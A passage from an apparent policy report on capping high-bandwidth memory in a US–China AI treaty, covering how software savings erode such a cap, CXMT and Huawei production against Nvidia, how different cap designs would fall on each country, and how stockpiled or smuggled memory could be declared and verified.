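The last comparison is probably the most useful, because DeepSeek rates the two models as roughly equal before the final stages of training. The comparison assumes the same number of bits per weight, and the training figure uses the rule of six operations per active weight per token. By these numbers, the memory for the weights fell about as fast as the arithmetic, while the memory for long contexts fell faster.

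All of this evidence comes from one developer that has prioritized small caches. Nobody seems to have measured how fast memory requirements fall across the industry. The evidence weakly suggests that a memory cap on long-context services would erode faster than a limit on arithmetic, and that other memory caps would erode about as fast as a limit on arithmetic.

The rapid savings from smaller caches can't continue for long. In the example with 100 users, the caches of V4.1-Flash take up 11 GB of 563 GB, so removing them completely would save only 2%. Unless the operator serves thousands of people at once, further progress would have to come from smaller weights or from moving more of the weights out of fast memory.

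### Who benefits from the savings

Using less memory per user does not necessarily reduce total memory use. DeepSeek presents its savings as a way to deploy AI on a larger scale, and it used some of the saved memory for a larger model, V4.1-Flash, which has almost twice as many weights as V4-Flash. Under a memory cap, operators would probably use their full allowance however efficient their software became. The cap would still limit AI use, but at a much higher level than its drafters intended.

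The savings are also available to every party, because Google and DeepSeek both published their methods. A method that doubles the number of users served per gigabyte does so for a country with ten million gigabytes as well as for one with a million. The ratio between the numbers of users they can serve stays the same, while the absolute gap grows. The smaller party may still gain something important if the savings let it run a model that did not fit in its memory before.

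Equal memory savings might favour the party with faster processors. Serving more users per gigabyte requires more arithmetic per gigabyte, so a chip with a slower processor reaches its limit sooner. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing power per gigabyte to grow from almost threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028. If software made memory plentiful on both companies' chips, operators with Nvidia chips would have more unused computing power to draw on.

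A memory cap would give every developer a stronger reason to look for algorithms that need less memory, so the cap may become less effective faster than past rates of improvement suggest.

### Lowering the cap over time

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap regularly. If software raises the work done per gigabyte by a factor of r each year, the cap after t years has to be:

Cap after t years = original cap / r^t

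| Yearly gain from software | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% |

These cuts are much steeper than the 13% a year that would offset a doubling of bandwidth per gigabyte every five years. They also exceed the rate at which hardware wears out. If chips last five years and a party stops buying them, its holdings fall by about a fifth of the original stock each year. To follow the table, it would have to switch off or destroy more than half of its working memory in the first year.

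This is a disadvantage compared with a limit on the FLOP in a training run. Negotiators can lower that limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 without anyone giving up any chips, because it applies only to future runs. A cap on H100-equivalents held would have the same problem as a cap on memory.

Measuring the progress would be difficult too. Reviewers could check each year how little memory the best open-weight model needs for a standard task, such as serving users with 128,000 tokens at a fixed level of quality. But DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning, and closed developers may have unpublished memory-saving methods. If new methods led to a lower cap, developers would have another reason to keep them secret.

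A party that benefits from the old cap could also block a revision. A treaty could reduce this risk by making the cuts automatic unless all parties vote to suspend them. The schedule would then depend on a forecast of software gains, and estimates of 2.2-fold and 3-fold a year differ by more than a factor of two after three years. Moderate automatic cuts, perhaps matched to the rate at which chips wear out, look feasible, but they would offset only part of the gain from software. A memory cap therefore seems better suited to an agreement of a few years than to a permanent one, unless the parties also restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would.

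## China's HBM production and the effect of equal caps

Even an agreement of a few years would need both the United States and China to accept its limits. American chip designers buy HBM from the three leading manufacturers. US export rules keep most of that memory from Chinese designers, and China's factories have barely begun to make it. The fourth premise of the case requires both countries to accept the same cap. Whether they would depends partly on how wide this gap in supply is and how fast it is closing.

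### CXMT's wafers and yields

CXMT is China's main hope for domestic HBM. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Nearly all of that revenue comes from ordinary memory.

Memory makers measure their capacity in wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut dies. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers CXMT can process each month and how many of them it uses for HBM:

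| End of year | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The later figures are based on the assumption that the Chinese government will push CXMT towards HBM. CXMT has commercial reasons to resist, because ordinary DRAM yields far more bits per wafer and currently earns a higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's 2026 share listing does not mention HBM. If ordinary memory stays this profitable, the forecast of 100,000 wafers could easily be too high.

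Much of the output is also defective. Wang and colleagues model a yield of about 35% for the dies in an eight-die HBM3 stack and 70% for stacking and packaging, so about 25% of the potential output works. Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters a similar range of 20–30% for HBM3E, the next generation, and put SK Hynix's yield at around 70%.

At a 25% yield, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output. Its 30,000 wafers a month therefore produce as much HBM as about 11,000 of SK Hynix's. If CXMT reached 100,000 wafers a month and a 70% yield by the end of 2028, its HBM output would be about nine times as high as at the end of 2026. Better yields would contribute almost as much to that growth as the additional wafers.

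### Reports on whether volume production has begun

Journalists and analysts have given different accounts of how far CXMT has got:

- In October 2025, Han and Li, in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei.
- Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, published after a 2026 trade fair, reported that CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of the year but had not placed any orders for mass production.
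- In June 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of HBM3 and might skip to HBM3E.
- On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun producing HBM3E in small quantities.
- On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. One person expected limited production to begin within two months.
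- On 25 November, Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, wrote that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet.
- On 7 December, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* described limited production as under way.

The October report is the best sourced, because it cites two people with knowledge of the plans and separates what both said from what only one said. EconoTimes gives no source for its claim that production has started.

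The conflict is partly about wording, since a factory that makes samples is already producing small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes a stage in between. In risk production, a factory makes chips before it has fully proved the process. The article suggests that mass production could follow in 2027. Most likely, as of early December 2026, CXMT has started limited production of HBM3E or is about to, and volume production is still some way off.

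CXMT's product also seems to be weaker than its name implies. One of Reuters's sources said that in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and one expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. Samsung is selling HBM4 and has sent customers samples of HBM4E. CXMT is going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory. Huawei and three other Chinese companies have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%, partly because of memory costs.

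### Other manufacturers and Huawei's own brand

The other Chinese sources of HBM are smaller or less certain. Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. It expects XMC and two others, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful capacity by 2030. YMTC has relevant experience bonding wafers for flash memory, but the model includes no HBM from it.

The packaging company JCET has shown an HBM3E packaging design with 960 GB/s per stack, but Wccftech reports that JCET cannot manufacture it. China's HBM industry still relies partly on imported equipment, some of which US rules restrict. According to Tom's Hardware, three Chinese companies are developing their own tools for assembling HBM stacks.

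Huawei sells HBM under its own brand, and Downing notes that Huawei has not named the source. The memory in the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's chip for decode, is called HiZQ 2.0. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version of the chip has four stacks of eight dies each, which is about what CXMT can make.

The speed fits less well, because four stacks with a combined bandwidth of 4 TB/s must each deliver 1 TB/s, about 50% more than each HBM3 stack in an H100. If CXMT's newest memory performs like HBM3, Huawei may be using a custom design or foreign stacks. Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to use custom, non-standard HBM, which would help them close the bandwidth gap.

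Huawei also plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). At the same area and pin speed, that would double a stack's bandwidth. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that Huawei and CXMT will both present research at a chip design conference in February 2027. A good design would not solve CXMT's yield problem, though, and might make it worse.

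### Epoch AI's model of Huawei and Nvidia

Epoch AI has modelled how many AI chips Huawei could build with Chinese-made HBM alone, and compared them with Nvidia's output. The calculation has four steps:

1. It takes SemiAnalysis' estimates of the wafers that CXMT and the world's other manufacturers use for HBM. These include the CXMT figures in the table above.
2. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, plus everything XMC makes. Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2028.
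3. It adjusts for yields and timing. The wafer figures for CXMT are rates at the end of each year, and a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These two timing assumptions cut Huawei's estimate for 2026 to a quarter.
4. It divides the usable memory by the amount in each chip, then multiplies the number of chips by their performance.

For 2026, the result is 240,000 of the small 950DTs, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips. The next table shows a year's output. Epoch AI calculated the leads and the Nvidia amounts, and the other amounts follow from its chip counts and ratios.

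| Year | Quantity | Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Memory (million GB) | 23 | 1,700 | 73 times |
| 2026 | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | 1 | 68 | 71 times |
| 2026 | Arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | 0.12 | 23 | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | Memory (million GB) | 220 | 2,400 | 11 times |
| 2028 | Bandwidth (million TB/s) | 9.4 | 300 | 32 times |
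| 2028 | Arithmetic (million H100-equivalents) | just under 1 | nearly 100 | about 100 times |

Nvidia's lead in arithmetic is its lead in memory multiplied by its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

In 2026 Nvidia is ahead mainly because it has far more memory. By 2028 Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM would have grown almost tenfold, but Nvidia's chips would do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, so chip quality would matter almost as much as memory quantity. Bandwidth per gigabyte also shifts in Nvidia's favor, from slightly lower than Huawei's in 2026 to 2.9 times as high in 2028.

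The figures for 2026 probably overstate Huawei's memory supply. Huawei would need 960,000 Chinese-made stacks for the 240,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with reports that no Chinese manufacturer had reached volume production by late November. CXMT may have supplied some HBM3 before it turned to HBM3E. If Huawei received only half the modelled amount, Nvidia would have about 146 times as much memory.

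The figures for 2028 depend on CXMT's wafers and yields, and on a chip that Nvidia has not finished designing. If Rubin Ultra had the same processor but 384 GB instead of the 256 GB that Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte would be about sixfold instead of ninefold. With 192 GB, it would be about twelvefold. The model also assumes that memory limits Huawei's chip production. If China runs short of processors or packaging first, Huawei will make fewer chips than the model predicts.

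None of this is likely to change the conclusion that Nvidia is far ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in computing power is more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, but Huawei still produces only 12–18% as much computing power as Nvidia does in 2028. Huawei's software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

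### An equal cap in gigabytes

People who call a cap fair may mean that both sides give up a similar amount, or that both can do similar things with what they are allowed to keep. For memory, these two meanings lead to very different treaties.

Suppose the United States and China could each add at most 100 million GB of HBM to their AI chips per year. In this example, Nvidia represents the United States and Huawei represents China, and Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

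| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from expected output in 2026 | 94% | None |
| Arithmetic from a full allowance in 2026 (million H100-equivalents) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Cut from expected output in 2028 | 96% | 55% |
| Arithmetic from a full allowance in 2028 (million H100-equivalents) | 3.8 | 0.4 |

In the first year, only the United States would have to make cuts, because China could not use its full allowance. With 23 million GB of HBM, China would add 0.12 million H100-equivalents, a twelfth of what the United States could add.

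By 2028 the cap would restrict both countries. China would have less than half the new computing power it could otherwise expect. The United States would lose far more but would still get nine times as much arithmetic as China from the same number of gigabytes. An American negotiator could fairly say that the cap had reduced the US lead from a hundredfold to ninefold, but a Chinese negotiator could object that equal limits on memory still left the two countries with very unequal computing power.

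Almost all of the ninefold advantage would apply to pretraining. For generating answers to a few users at a time, the relevant advantage is 2.9 times the bandwidth per gigabyte.

Huawei could reduce the disadvantage by using more processing power per gigabyte of memory, if its manufacturing partners could supply enough processors. China could eliminate it by filling its allowance with Nvidia's chips, but only if the United States agreed to sell them.

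### An equal cap in gigabytes per second

In 2026 both companies' new chips have about 40 GB/s of bandwidth for each gigabyte. A cap of 4 million TB/s a year would therefore have almost the same effect in that year as the cap of 100 million GB. The difference appears later, when Nvidia's memory becomes faster:

| Allowance for new chips in 2028 | United States (million H100-equivalents) | China (million H100-equivalents) |
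|---|---|---|
| 100 million GB | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 million TB/s | 1.3 | 0.4 |

China does equally well under both caps because Huawei's chips in the model have about the same bandwidth per gigabyte in 2028 as in 2026. The United States gets a third as much arithmetic under the bandwidth cap as under the capacity cap, because each of its faster chips uses more of the bandwidth allowance.

The two countries would also have the same total bandwidth, so they could generate text for small numbers of users at about the same rate. China would have 2.9 times as much memory capacity for large models and long contexts, while the United States could still do three times as much arithmetic.

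This advantage hardly changes between 2026 and 2028, so a cap on gigabytes per second is fairer and more predictable for China than a cap on gigabytes.

The same ratios show what each unit would cost the United States. Suppose that negotiators set an equal cap at the level of Huawei's expected output in 2028:

| Unit of the cap | Share of its output that Nvidia keeps | Nvidia's remaining lead in arithmetic |
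|---|---|---|
| GB | 1/11 | 9 times |
| GB/s | 1/32 | 3 times |
| H100-equivalents | 1/100 | None |

Nvidia starts with a hundredfold lead in arithmetic in every row. How much of that lead the United States keeps depends on the unit of the cap. Of the three equal caps, the one on gigabytes is the mildest for the United States and the one on arithmetic is the harshest.

### How the scope of the cap changes the comparison

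These ratios cover only the chips that Huawei can build with Chinese HBM. Its expected output for 2026 is much larger, because it also uses slower memory in the 950PR and foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled. A treaty that counted all of this memory would start from different numbers:

| Nvidia's lead in 2026 | Chinese HBM only | All of Huawei's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 73 times | 9 times |
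| Bandwidth | 71 times | 18 times |
| Arithmetic | nearly 200 times | 26 times |

Under a broad definition of memory, Huawei's total would be about 182 million GB, so an equal cap of 100 million GB would force China to cut its output by 45% in the first year. Under a proportional cap, the broad definition would help China, because its allowance would be based on 182 million GB instead of the 23 million GB counted under a narrow definition. China would therefore want a narrow definition with an equal cap and a broad one with a proportional cap, while the United States would tend to want the opposite.

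Companies are also imperfect stand-ins for countries. Other American designers buy much of the HBM that Nvidia does not, so the gap between the two countries' industries is probably wider than the gap between the two companies. But Nvidia sells many of its chips abroad, and a cap on each country's holdings would count those chips in the countries where they are kept.

### Equal ceilings, proportional cuts and production freezes

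The next table compares three kinds of cap by their effect in 2028. It again counts only Chinese HBM for Huawei.

| Cap on annual production | Nvidia (million GB) | Below its forecast | Huawei (million GB) | Below its forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2,400 | – | 220 | – |
| Equal ceiling of 100 million GB | 100 | 96% | 100 | 55% |
| Both halve their 2026 output | 850 | 65% | 12 | 95% |
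| Both freeze at their 2026 output | 1,700 | 29% | 23 | 90% |

The proportional cut takes the same percentage from both sides' output in 2026, but Huawei would lose a much larger share of its expected 2028 output because its production is growing faster. A freeze would also take a larger share of Huawei's expected output.

Neither government appears to have taken a public position on any of these caps, so the objections below are inferences from the figures, except where someone has stated a related view.

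The United States would object that equal caps make it give up nearly all of its production while China gives up none in the first year. It would also worry about Huawei, which is now held back by a shortage of HBM. If Nvidia needed 94% less memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have a great deal of HBM to sell, and the shortage would end unless the export controls held. China's best objection is that an allowance in gigabytes is worth much less to a country with slower chips. It could add that the allowance would be of little use while export controls stop it from buying the memory to fill it, and it would probably ask the United States to lift them as part of the deal.

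China would object that a proportional cut makes a 73-to-1 ratio permanent just as the ratio was about to fall to 11 to 1. The United States would object that it already restricts China's memory through export controls without limiting its own, so it would be accepting limits on its own memory in return for something it largely has. The think tank IFP has stated a similar view, that controls should be used to restrict China's computing power, though it was writing about exports, not a treaty.

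China would see a production freeze as a ban on building an industry that its rivals already have, even though nobody would have to shut anything down. CXMT would have to stop at roughly the point where its HBM lines were starting to work. A freeze would also be a problem for the United States because it would bind South Korea. Epoch AI expects SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, and the companies would want compensation or an exemption.

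The date of a freeze would matter almost as much as its terms. If the parties froze production at 2028 levels instead of 2026 levels, Huawei's allowance would be almost ten times as large, while Nvidia's would be only about 40% larger. China would therefore gain from long negotiations, and the United States from an early baseline year.

A compromise could set different ceilings and bring them closer together over time. For example, the United States might begin at 800 million GB a year and fall to 300 million, while China could grow to 100 million. China would accept a lower ceiling than its rival in return for a much better ratio of its memory to America's than it has now. The United States would keep a threefold lead in memory and a larger one in arithmetic. This is compatible with the production figures, but they aren't evidence that either government would want it.

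Negotiators could also adjust the caps for chip quality. To give China as much arithmetic capacity as the United States in 2028, they would have to allow it nine times as many gigabytes, and revise that figure with every new generation of chips. The treaty would then limit arithmetic capacity, expressed in gigabytes, and would lose most of the simplicity that made memory attractive.

The fourth premise therefore looks weak at present. An equal cap on gigabytes would let the United States keep more of its hardware and more of its lead than an equal cap on H100-equivalents would, making it easier for the United States to accept and harder for China.

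## Declaring memory stockpiled before the controls

Under any cap the United States and China agreed on, each would first have to declare how much memory it already has. The hardest part of this baseline declaration is loose stacks, meaning those not yet attached to a processor. A cap on installed hardware would not count them, but a packaging company could turn them into AI chips long after the agreement began.

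Loose stacks are also easy to hide. A stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so 13 million of them would take up about a cubic metre, or perhaps a few shipping containers if packed in protective trays. They use no electricity and need no cooling, so they would not show up in the satellite images used to spot data centres. They can be stored for years. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei is still building chips in 2026 with memory that Chinese companies bought in 2024.

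### How China acquired 13 million stacks

Chinese companies began buying extra HBM from Samsung in early 2024 because they expected US restrictions, according to *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). The buyers included Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and satellite manufacturers. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the newest memory. The reporters' sources said the size of the stockpile was hard to estimate.

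The US rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that gap. The table follows from their figures:

| Source of the memory | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Samsung directly, before the rule | 4.4 |
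| Samsung directly, between the rule and the compliance date | 7.0 |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 |

Other accounts mostly group the same numbers differently. AI Frontiers writes that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the final month. Since 4.4 million and 1.6 million add up to 6 million, AI Frontiers probably credited Samsung with the stacks that came from elsewhere. Epoch AI gives "more than 10 million" stacks in one place and 13 million in another. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, which may explain the lower figure.

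The accounts also differ on who bought the memory. When Patel and colleagues published the total in April 2025, they attributed all of it to Huawei. In their September article, they wrote that Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei.

The agreement on 13 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later accounts probably rely on the April article. Yang and colleagues' reporting independently supports the claim that memory was stockpiled, but not the total.

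At 16 GB per stack, 13 million stacks hold 208 million GB. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could equip about 1.6 million chips, or 1.3 million if 80% of the packages work. That would be roughly a million H100-equivalents. The stockpile held nine times as much memory as Huawei would get from Chinese factories in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, but an eighth as much as Nvidia would use that year.

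### How much is left

Epoch AI estimates what remained at the start of 2026 in four steps:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stacks, which held 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. The finished chips contain 97 million GB.
3. Only 80% of packages worked, so Huawei used up 122 million GB to make them.
4. About 45 million GB remained, or 2.8 million stacks. At the same yield, that is enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

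Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up the rest in 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. If either is right, most of this memory would already be inside Ascend chips when a treaty began in 2027, and inspectors could count it more easily there.

The remainder is hard to estimate because it is the difference between two larger uncertain numbers. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

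| Assumption | Stacks Huawei had left |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2.8 million |
| 70% of packages worked | 1.7 million |
| 90% of packages worked | 3.6 million |
| Huawei received all 13 million stacks | 5.4 million |

These figures exclude stacks that other Chinese companies kept. If Huawei received 80%, the others had 2.6 million, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many they have used.

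### Estimating smuggled memory from company revenue

Smugglers have added to China's supply since the controls began, partly by attaching HBM to decoy processors. Wang and colleagues describe another route, in which foreign offices or partner companies in third countries obtain the memory and re-export it. They wrote in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 from memory suppliers.

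Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday, the two companies in the alleged decoy scheme of early 2025. It treats revenue above the usual level as income from smuggling, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and attributes 80% of the result to Huawei. For 2025, it estimates that Huawei got enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have needed 24 million GB to make that many, slightly more than Epoch AI expects it to get from Chinese factories in 2026. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get enough smuggled memory for 80,000 of the small 950DTs.

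There are several problems with this method:

- Revenue can rise because prices rise. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May ‘26 Edition* (2026) reports that the value of the world's memory exports reached a record in April 2026, while the volume was largely unchanged from a year earlier. This is a bigger problem for the 2026 estimate than for early 2025, before the surge in memory prices.
- The result depends on the assumed price. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would mean half as much memory. The $4,000 street price that The Information reported for HBM3E works out at more than $100 per GB, although it includes the smugglers' profit.
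- CoAsia reportedly supplied Faraday, so the same stack could raise the revenue of both companies. Adding the two increases together would count it twice.
- Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but the April 2025 article described CoAsia's shipments as HBM2E, which would not suit the 950DT.
- The two companies' accounts cannot reveal what other smugglers sell.

The estimate could therefore be much too high or much too low. Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative" and offers it as a scenario. The estimate suggests that smuggling could matter a lot to Huawei, but a treaty body could hardly use it to accuse a country of cheating.

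### When a stack starts to count

Suppose a treaty allowed a party 100 million GB of high-bandwidth memory. The party has 60 million GB in working data centres, 10 million GB in finished chips still in warehouses, and 45 million GB in loose stacks, about what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left.

| A stack counts when the party | Declared total (million GB) | Position under the cap | Memory left out (million GB) |
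|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it in a data centre | 60 | 40 below | 55 |
| Packages it with a processor | 70 | 30 below | 45 |
| Holds it in any form | 115 | 15 above | None |

A rule that counts only installed memory is the easiest to check, because inspectors just have to visit data centres. But a party could keep any number of finished chips in a warehouse and install them as soon as it left the treaty.

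Counting memory at packaging would lengthen the warning time, because a party would have to send its loose stacks through a packaging factory, which inspectors could watch, before using them. But the party could still build up an unlimited reserve of loose stacks. The 45 million GB in this example would make 280,000 910C chips, so the reserve could be worth more to the party than some of the hardware it had declared.

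Counting everything a party holds closes this gap but requires inspectors to look for objects the size of a fingernail. It also makes the declaration harder for the United States and its suppliers. If one month of Nvidia's 2026 memory supply is waiting between the memory factories and the packaging lines, that is about 140 million GB by Epoch AI's figures, or two-thirds of the original Chinese stockpile. Much of it would be in South Korea and Taiwan, so the treaty would have to specify whose total it counts toward.

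The best rule is probably to count everything held, but let parties keep loose stacks in sealed, inspected stores under a separate limit. A party could take stacks out to replace memory it had retired. Companies could then legally keep working stock, and any loose stack that inspectors found elsewhere would be a violation.

### Scrapped, salvaged and spare memory

A party could easily blame missing stacks on broken hardware. In Epoch AI's calculation, failed packages account for 24 million GB, or 1.5 million stacks. Many of those stacks may still work, because a package can fail when only its processor or wiring is faulty. If Huawei removed all the stacks as smugglers do and a third survived, it would have enough for about 50,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

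A treaty could count every stack of high-bandwidth memory as working until inspectors see it destroyed. Crushing a stack is cheap, and an owner would lose nothing by crushing a worthless one. The same rule would cover retired chips, whose memory might stay useful longer than their processors. Memory that broke or was scrapped before the treaty began is harder to account for, because the owner may have no proof that it was destroyed. The parties would have to accept some unexplained losses at the start.

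Spare chips should count in full. Data centres need some to replace failed chips, but if the treaty exempted spares, a party could label any uninstalled chip a spare. Negotiators could instead raise the cap by a few percent to allow for them.

### Amnesty for smuggled memory

Much of the stockpile was probably legal when Chinese companies bought it. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a think tank analysis, explains that before December 2024 the United States had no country-wide limit on HBM exports to China, only restrictions on some users and uses that were too limited to matter strategically. It is less clear whether other companies could legally pass stacks on to Huawei, which was already under US restrictions. Smuggling HBM into China after the compliance date more clearly violated US rules, though China does not recognise those rules as binding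 on it.

If the United States could use a declaration to prosecute suppliers or demand the memory back, China would have a strong reason to leave smuggled stacks out. An accurate baseline therefore seems to require some form of amnesty. The United States might promise not to use the declaration as evidence and let China keep the memory if it counted towards the cap.

Washington could reasonably object that an amnesty for smuggled memory would reward smuggling. Under a proportional cap, it would even give China a larger allowance. If both sides had to halve their holdings, and China had 100 million GB of legal memory and 20 million GB of smuggled memory, a full amnesty would let it keep 60 million GB. Basing the allowance on legal memory alone would reduce it to 50 million GB, but then China would lose 10 million GB by admitting which memory was smuggled.

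An amnesty could also encourage smuggling if traders expected it, so it should cover only memory that a party acquired before a date already in the past. China might prefer to declare types and quantities without naming suppliers. That would protect the people involved but make the declaration harder to compare with sales records.

### Buying ahead of an agreement

The 2024 stockpile shows how buyers respond to a warning. AI Frontiers reports that the United States signaled the controls for nine months before the rule appeared. If the 6 million stacks outside the final month arrived evenly over those nine months, purchases in the final month were about ten times the earlier monthly rate. AI Frontiers recommends that the United States announce future controls with as little notice as possible. Treaty negotiators cannot do that, because the countries they want to limit take part in the talks,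 which could easily last for years.

How much a party gains by buying early depends on the cap:

- Under an equal cap on holdings, it gains nothing from memory above the limit unless it hides it.
- Under a proportional cap, every extra gigabyte raises its allowance.
- Under a cap on annual production, it keeps the whole stockpile in addition to what it may make later. If the cap were 100 million GB a year, 208 million GB would be worth two extra years of production.

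Negotiators could remove most of the gain from stockpiling by basing allowances on what each party held at a date before the talks began. Later purchases would count towards a party's total without raising its limit. Under a production cap, negotiators could subtract those purchases from future allowances. Either method requires reliable records from a period before the parties had agreed to keep them.

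China would find it harder to repeat its 2024 purchases now, even without export controls. Samsung had memory to sell partly because it had failed to win business from Western AI chip designers, according to Patel and colleagues' September 2025 article. In today's shortage, American companies could more easily stockpile during negotiations, because they already buy most of the supply.

### What inspectors learned from Syria's declaration

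The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful precedent because it also starts with declarations of existing stocks. A country has 30 days after joining to declare its chemical weapons, and must report any it has transferred or received since 1946. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations and watches the destruction. By July 2023, it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

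Finding undeclared weapons was much harder. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed and destroyed. But samples from Syrian sites contained traces of chemicals that did not match the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. By late 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven. After the government fell that December, the OPCW received information about more than 100 other sites that might have been part of the programme.

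Memory inspectors would have an even harder job than the inspectors in Syria in one respect, because a stack leaves no chemical trace in a warehouse after someone moves it. But they would have the advantage that nearly all the HBM in China's stockpile came from a few foreign companies that keep sales records, whereas Syria could make its weapons in secret.

### Checking a declaration against other records

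Samsung's records would be the best test of a Chinese declaration. If China had reported at the end of 2024 that its companies had acquired 8 million stacks, the records should have shown direct sales of 11.4 million. But a supplier's records cover only its own customers, so they would not show which Chinese company had the memory a year later, or that a buyer in Taiwan had sent it on to China. South Korea would also have to order its companies to disclose confidential sales, which is a strong reason to include South Korea in the treaty.

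Customs data would help less because the international customs category for memory chips does not separate HBM from ordinary memory. *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), a government notice to exporters, announced a US filing code for exports under the country's HBM exception, but most HBM goes straight from South Korea to packaging companies elsewhere in Asia and never appears in American export filings. Customs records would also miss smuggled stacks.

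Chip production can show that a declaration is too low. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs and 80% of packages worked, Huawei would have needed about 7.3 million HBM stacks. Chinese factories made very little HBM at the time, so a declaration of 5 million foreign stacks would have been false.

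This test depends on an accurate chip count. Patel and colleagues rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascends, a quarter of their own estimate. With that figure, Huawei would have needed only 2 million stacks even if every chip were a 910C, so the declaration of 5 million would have looked plausible. Inspectors in the chip factories could establish how many chips were made, but they still could not detect stacks that Huawei never used.

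Inspectors could learn a little more by taking chips apart. Teardowns like the one that revealed Korean memory in the 910C could stop a party from passing off foreign memory as its own production. The research firm TechInsights did that teardown, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*.

Together, these records would probably expose a declaration that left out half of a large stockpile. A smaller lie could easily go undetected, because the number of stacks lost in packaging is uncertain by about a million in either direction. A million hidden stacks would be enough for 100,000 910Cs, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.3% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, so it would barely change the balance between the two countries. But it is 5,000 times the computing power that MIRI's draft would allow in an unmonitored cluster. An error of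 this size could be acceptable in a treaty meant to keep the two industries in proportion, but a treaty meant to prevent secret training would also need a way to find the chips once someone had built and installed them.

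## Counting memory at the factory

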